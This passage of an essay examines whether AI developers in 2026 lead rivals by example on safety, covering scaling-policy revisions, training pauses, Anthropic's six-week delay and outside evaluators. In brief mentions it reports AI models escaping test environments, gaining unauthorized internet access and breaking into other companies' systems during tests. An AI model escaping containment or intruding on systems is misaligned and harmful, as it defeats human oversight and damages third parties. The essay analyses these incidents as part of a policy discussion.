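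In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that a developer could do harm by pausing alone. If others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. If Anthropic is right, an AI developer that restrains itself alone can leave the group worse off, unlike a lone contributor in a laboratory experiment. This is a forecast, and Anthropic says the situation has not yet arisen.

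An AI race in which the least careful developer determines the outcome resembles the weakest-link game, except that a developer may well profit from skipping a precaution.

Unlike contributions in a laboratory game, restraint by AI developers affects people outside the group. Even if all the developers agreed on the amount of restraint that suited them jointly, they could still ignore most of the people who bear the risk, as well as the patients who would wait longer for the cures that Amodei expects from AI.

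There is also no control group, since nobody can observe how the same companies would have acted if Anthropic had kept quiet. When several developers become more cautious in the same month, they may be following each other or reacting to the same news. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This doesn't show whether restraint slowed development, since the pace might have been higher or the same without it.

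### A promise to pause, and its withdrawal

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make dangerous weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, describes the policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

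People disagree about whether this was ever a promise to stop alone. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter cited an earlier explanation of if-then commitments that mentioned delaying development "if needed". The commenter conceded that this was not explicitly a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for when rivals carry on. However, the explanation also raised the possibility that such commitments would be too hard to enforce across the board.

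Other companies seem to have followed Anthropic's announcement of the policy. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have done so since. This is probably the industry's best example of leading by words. But a document about future safeguards takes little effort to write. California, New York and the European Union have also since begun to require such frameworks, so some of the later adopters may have been responding to governments rather than to Anthropic.

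Anthropic also acted on the policy in May 2025, when it turned on stricter safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions about biological and chemical weapons. It says that some other companies now use similar filters, and that it was able to introduce the safeguards alone at a reasonable cost. Rivals therefore copied an affordable deed, which is weak evidence of whether they would copy an expensive one.

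Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, replacing the company's earlier commitments before the costly ones were ever triggered. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the company's case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. And a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards planned for the most capable models, since the security needed to stop the best-equipped state hackers is "currently not possible", according to a RAND report that Anthropic cites. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise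 to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's pledge was public and required no sacrifice while it was in force, and Anthropic withdrew it before keeping it would have required the greatest sacrifice. Leaders in Erfurt also cut their contributions, but in response to followers who gave less than the leaders did. Anthropic cut back its promise because it expected rivals to fall short, before any had clearly done so.

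The remaining commitments depend on competitors. Anthropic says it will keep to its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. The Zurich students made similar statements in their contribution tables. This condition protects a would-be leader from being exploited, but it also means that nobody goes first and sets an example. If every developer published the same condition, all of them might wait indefinitely, even though each would slow down if it saw the others doing so.

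### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

A report summarised by Fudan University applies the same logic to an industry-wide pause. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. The pause would therefore require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop together and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic made its own conditional pledge in June 2026, which would have applied only if every rival did the same. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blogger argues that Anthropic will never have to keep this pledge because one of its rivals will never stop.

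In July, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called on people to prepare for the possibility of slowing down, according to the blogger thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Such a letter commits its signatories to very little, so a company can sign it whatever it plans to do. Thezvi writes that the debate that followed became more alarmed when details emerged of OpenAI's agents attacking another company's systems during a test.

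Amodei wrote a first essay on 12 September because of the incident and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's who could check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments. It also proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

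Anthropic committed immediately and unconditionally to the proposal on evaluators, the only one that bound it. The rest were recommendations, and Amodei conceded that some of the coordination he wanted would be legally difficult without government support. Developers that agree to hold back products may violate antitrust law.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called this a rare moment of agreement between the major laboratories on something so critical, while other forces still pushed for acceleration. At the end of the month, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that, according to Amodei, called for similar steps across the industry.

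This is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer moving first and another following. Admitting evaluators is also a sacrifice, since it exposes a company's secrets and mistakes. But both companies were reacting to the same incidents that summer, and OpenAI, whose agents had caused the worst of them, had its own reasons to accept outside inspection.

The promise has been only partly kept. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the laboratories with letting evaluators in but finds that, to protect their intellectual property, they have not given them fully employee-like access. METR still received considerable access. Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff, and they published the estimate that Anthropic's development had doubled in speed.

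In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, also reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier that year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. Evaluators who publish uncomfortable findings give rivals better information than a company's own statement does, even when the evaluators' access is incomplete.

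### Pauses that followed a developer's own incidents

OpenAI has stopped work more openly than any other developer, each time because of a problem of its own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August it paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. In September it paused again when a research model gained limited access to the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

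On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorized behaviour.

These decisions probably cost OpenAI money. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the company says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Eleven days is about an eighth of a three-month lead, and a model kept off the market earns nothing. The shelved model is easier to verify than the pause, because anyone can check whether a product is on sale, but outsiders must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of what it stopped training and when.

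A rival could learn little about a developer's motives from a pause that follows a safety incident. A company whose model has escaped its test environment has to repair the environment before it can safely continue, and has to reassure customers and governments, whether or not it cares about the pace of the industry. Suppose that half of all developers would accept real losses for safety and always pause after an incident, and that nine in ten of the others would also pause then. By the formula for a sincere leader, seeing a pause raises the probability that a developer belongs to the first group from 50% to only 53%. If the first group would also always pause without an incident, but only three in ten of the others would, seeing such a pause would raise the probability to 77%.

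A pause after an incident is therefore a weak test of leading by example. It can still set a useful precedent, because other companies may find it harder to carry on after their own incidents when a rival has stopped. Anthropic said in July that its models had broken into three organisations, Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, and Google reported in September that a model had got into three companies during a test in May. KTVU notes that Google disclosed this only after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic paused some of its training environments during the summer, and Meta delayed a model. But both had their own incidents to consider, so neither decision shows that they were following OpenAI.

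Amodei wrote in September that every developer should behave as if it had suffered the worst of the incidents itself. A company that did so without having had an incident would give its rivals much better evidence of its intentions.

### A delay without an incident

Anthropic presents its six-week delay as a step of this kind. The company put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

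Anthropic also had incidents in the summer, so the statement that none prompted the delay is hard to test. More importantly, outsiders can't see the delay itself. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins.

One piece of evidence doesn't rest on an essay. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, ahead of its first public share sale in November, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Companies risk legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. Announcements in the experiments never carried such a penalty. The prospectus statement is therefore not cheap talk, but it is evidence only of the delay, not of what the company did with the time.

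#### What the delay cost

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the typical gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would offset part of the delay.

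Some of what Anthropic did with the time benefits Anthropic directly. It strengthened the protection of its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Stolen weights could be dangerous, but the weights are also the company's most valuable property. In the game's terms, this contribution has a private return on top of the share that everyone receives.

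A slowdown may suit a developer's business in other ways. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this doesn't prove that investors saw the delay as good for the company. Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy them. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus a month earlier, so its cost should already have been in the share price.

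Anthropic had made a longer sacrifice earlier in the year with much less publicity. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. If his account is right, Anthropic gave up more in this case than in any other act of restraint on its record. The timing made it a weaker example to others, because rivals didn't learn Amodei's estimate of the loss until months after the model had come out.

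#### What the delay contributed

A sacrifice can be large for the leader and still contribute little to the public good. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated how long the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of two to three days, or one day for every 14 to 21 days of delay, though he thinks the model underestimates the effect somewhat. The effect is small because research continues while pretraining is delayed, and progress in the model depends heavily on research.

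Lifland expects more from a less dramatic measure, Anthropic's rule that it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make later models more capable. Security, alignment and safety work is exempt. If Anthropic kept to this rule throughout the automation of AI development, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that sets the waiting period at 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

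| Measure | Full automation of AI research put off by | Automation of nearly all office work put off by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days after each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates come from one group's model, and Lifland says they are very uncertain. In them, a single delay achieves much less than a waiting period because the waiting period applies to every new AI model. If AI models help build their successors, each wait also postpones the faster progress that would have followed.

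The waiting period is even harder to observe than the delay, because the company itself decides which work counts as safety research and which as capabilities research, and the same experiment can often serve both. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop the rule without breaking its word.

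### What rivals did next

The most direct test of leading by example is what the followers do. The autumn of 2026 offers the following sequence.

| Date | Call for restraint or act of restraint | Release or resumption |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | |
| About 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
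| 28 September | OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 29 September | White House accord | |
| 1 October | | OpenAI resumes training |
| Mid-October to 18 November | | Google releases four Gemini 4 models |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay, with the six-week delay; OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | |

Anthropic released a new model ten days after calling for a slower pace. The release is consistent with what Amodei wrote, because he had defined pacing as taking enough time for safety, not halting progress. A follower who watches the leader's actions would have learned more from the release than from the definition. Ada's group is in the same position when she recommends 25 tokens and gives 10.

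The dates are not evidence that one company responded to another. Companies plan releases long in advance, and Anthropic must have prepared the September model well before OpenAI's pause. By early December, the six-week delay was also too recent for a rival to have rearranged its training schedule in response.

Google has the weakest record of matching restraint. The last of its four models, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November, and Google says it ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development that Amodei thinks most needs a speed limit. But people outside Google might not know if it had postponed a training run. The public sees the products a company ships but not all of its restraint, so the record is biased towards the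 conclusion that no one followed.

OpenAI answered Amodei's second essay within hours, with a proposal rather than a delay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI systems may surpass people, which developers could relax as safety methods improved. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

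### Whether talk without a sacrifice can help

The case for safety statements starts from OpenAI's claim that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. If AI developers are conditional cooperators, this ignorance may be what stops them from cooperating, because each sees the others' products but not their intentions. A company can tell its rivals what they need to know by publishing the conditions under which it would slow down, and it can do this without first giving up its lead.

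Public statements may also be the only practical way for competing developers to coordinate restraint. In the contest experiment at Maastricht, rival leaders who could only set an example spent less when they could chat privately. Competing companies can't safely discuss their release dates in private, but they can tell a legislature what rules they would accept, and a law doesn't require them to trust each other. Amodei argues for legislation on the grounds that a single company that didn't keep to safety standards could put the public at risk, even if most developers did.

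Those who want to see sacrifices can reply that every developer would like its rivals to slow down, so a call for restraint does not by itself show that a developer intends to restrain itself. Support for a law is somewhat better evidence, because the law would also bind the company that asked for it. But a company can also gain from rules that it can follow more easily than its competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes this objection, arguing that rules aimed at laboratories with large legal departments would let the leading companies write them and shut others out. Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of the objection but does not help a company that is about to catch up with the leaders.

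Lifland and his colleagues would go much further than either Anthropic or OpenAI. They want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to "signal seriousness to China", then negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. This is a form of leading by example that limits the leader's loss if the follower doesn't respond. The leader makes a sacrifice because the follower has little reason to believe words.

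Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first, because the technology has great benefits, and because he thinks it can be built safely. Both sides agree that the United States leads China, a lead Amodei generally puts at six to 12 months at most. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If he is right, no American company can provide that much time alone, and one company's example is useful only if it helps bring about an agreement.

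In Amodei's account, examples spread through competition for hires, which requires neither trust nor sacrifice. Anthropic asks the people it hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and he calls this a race to the top. Even a selfish company would copy the leader because copying helps it hire, an incentive that the public goods game lacks.

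The mechanism should work best for practices that require little sacrifice and that employees admire, such as publishing a safety policy. It is less likely to make a company give up months of progress. The evidence for it also comes from Amodei himself, and thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much the practice matters. Amodei acknowledges that the leading company has the most influence over the others, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

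A way to check what companies do would help both kinds of leadership. OpenAI has taken a small step by promising to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, even though competitors could learn from the figures. It wants to use perplexity, along with other tests, to define the thresholds at which developers would have to prove that their safeguards are good enough. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure.

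But outsiders can't verify the figures, which come from OpenAI's internal code, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* also notes that OpenAI did not propose where to set the first limit, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen if they didn't.
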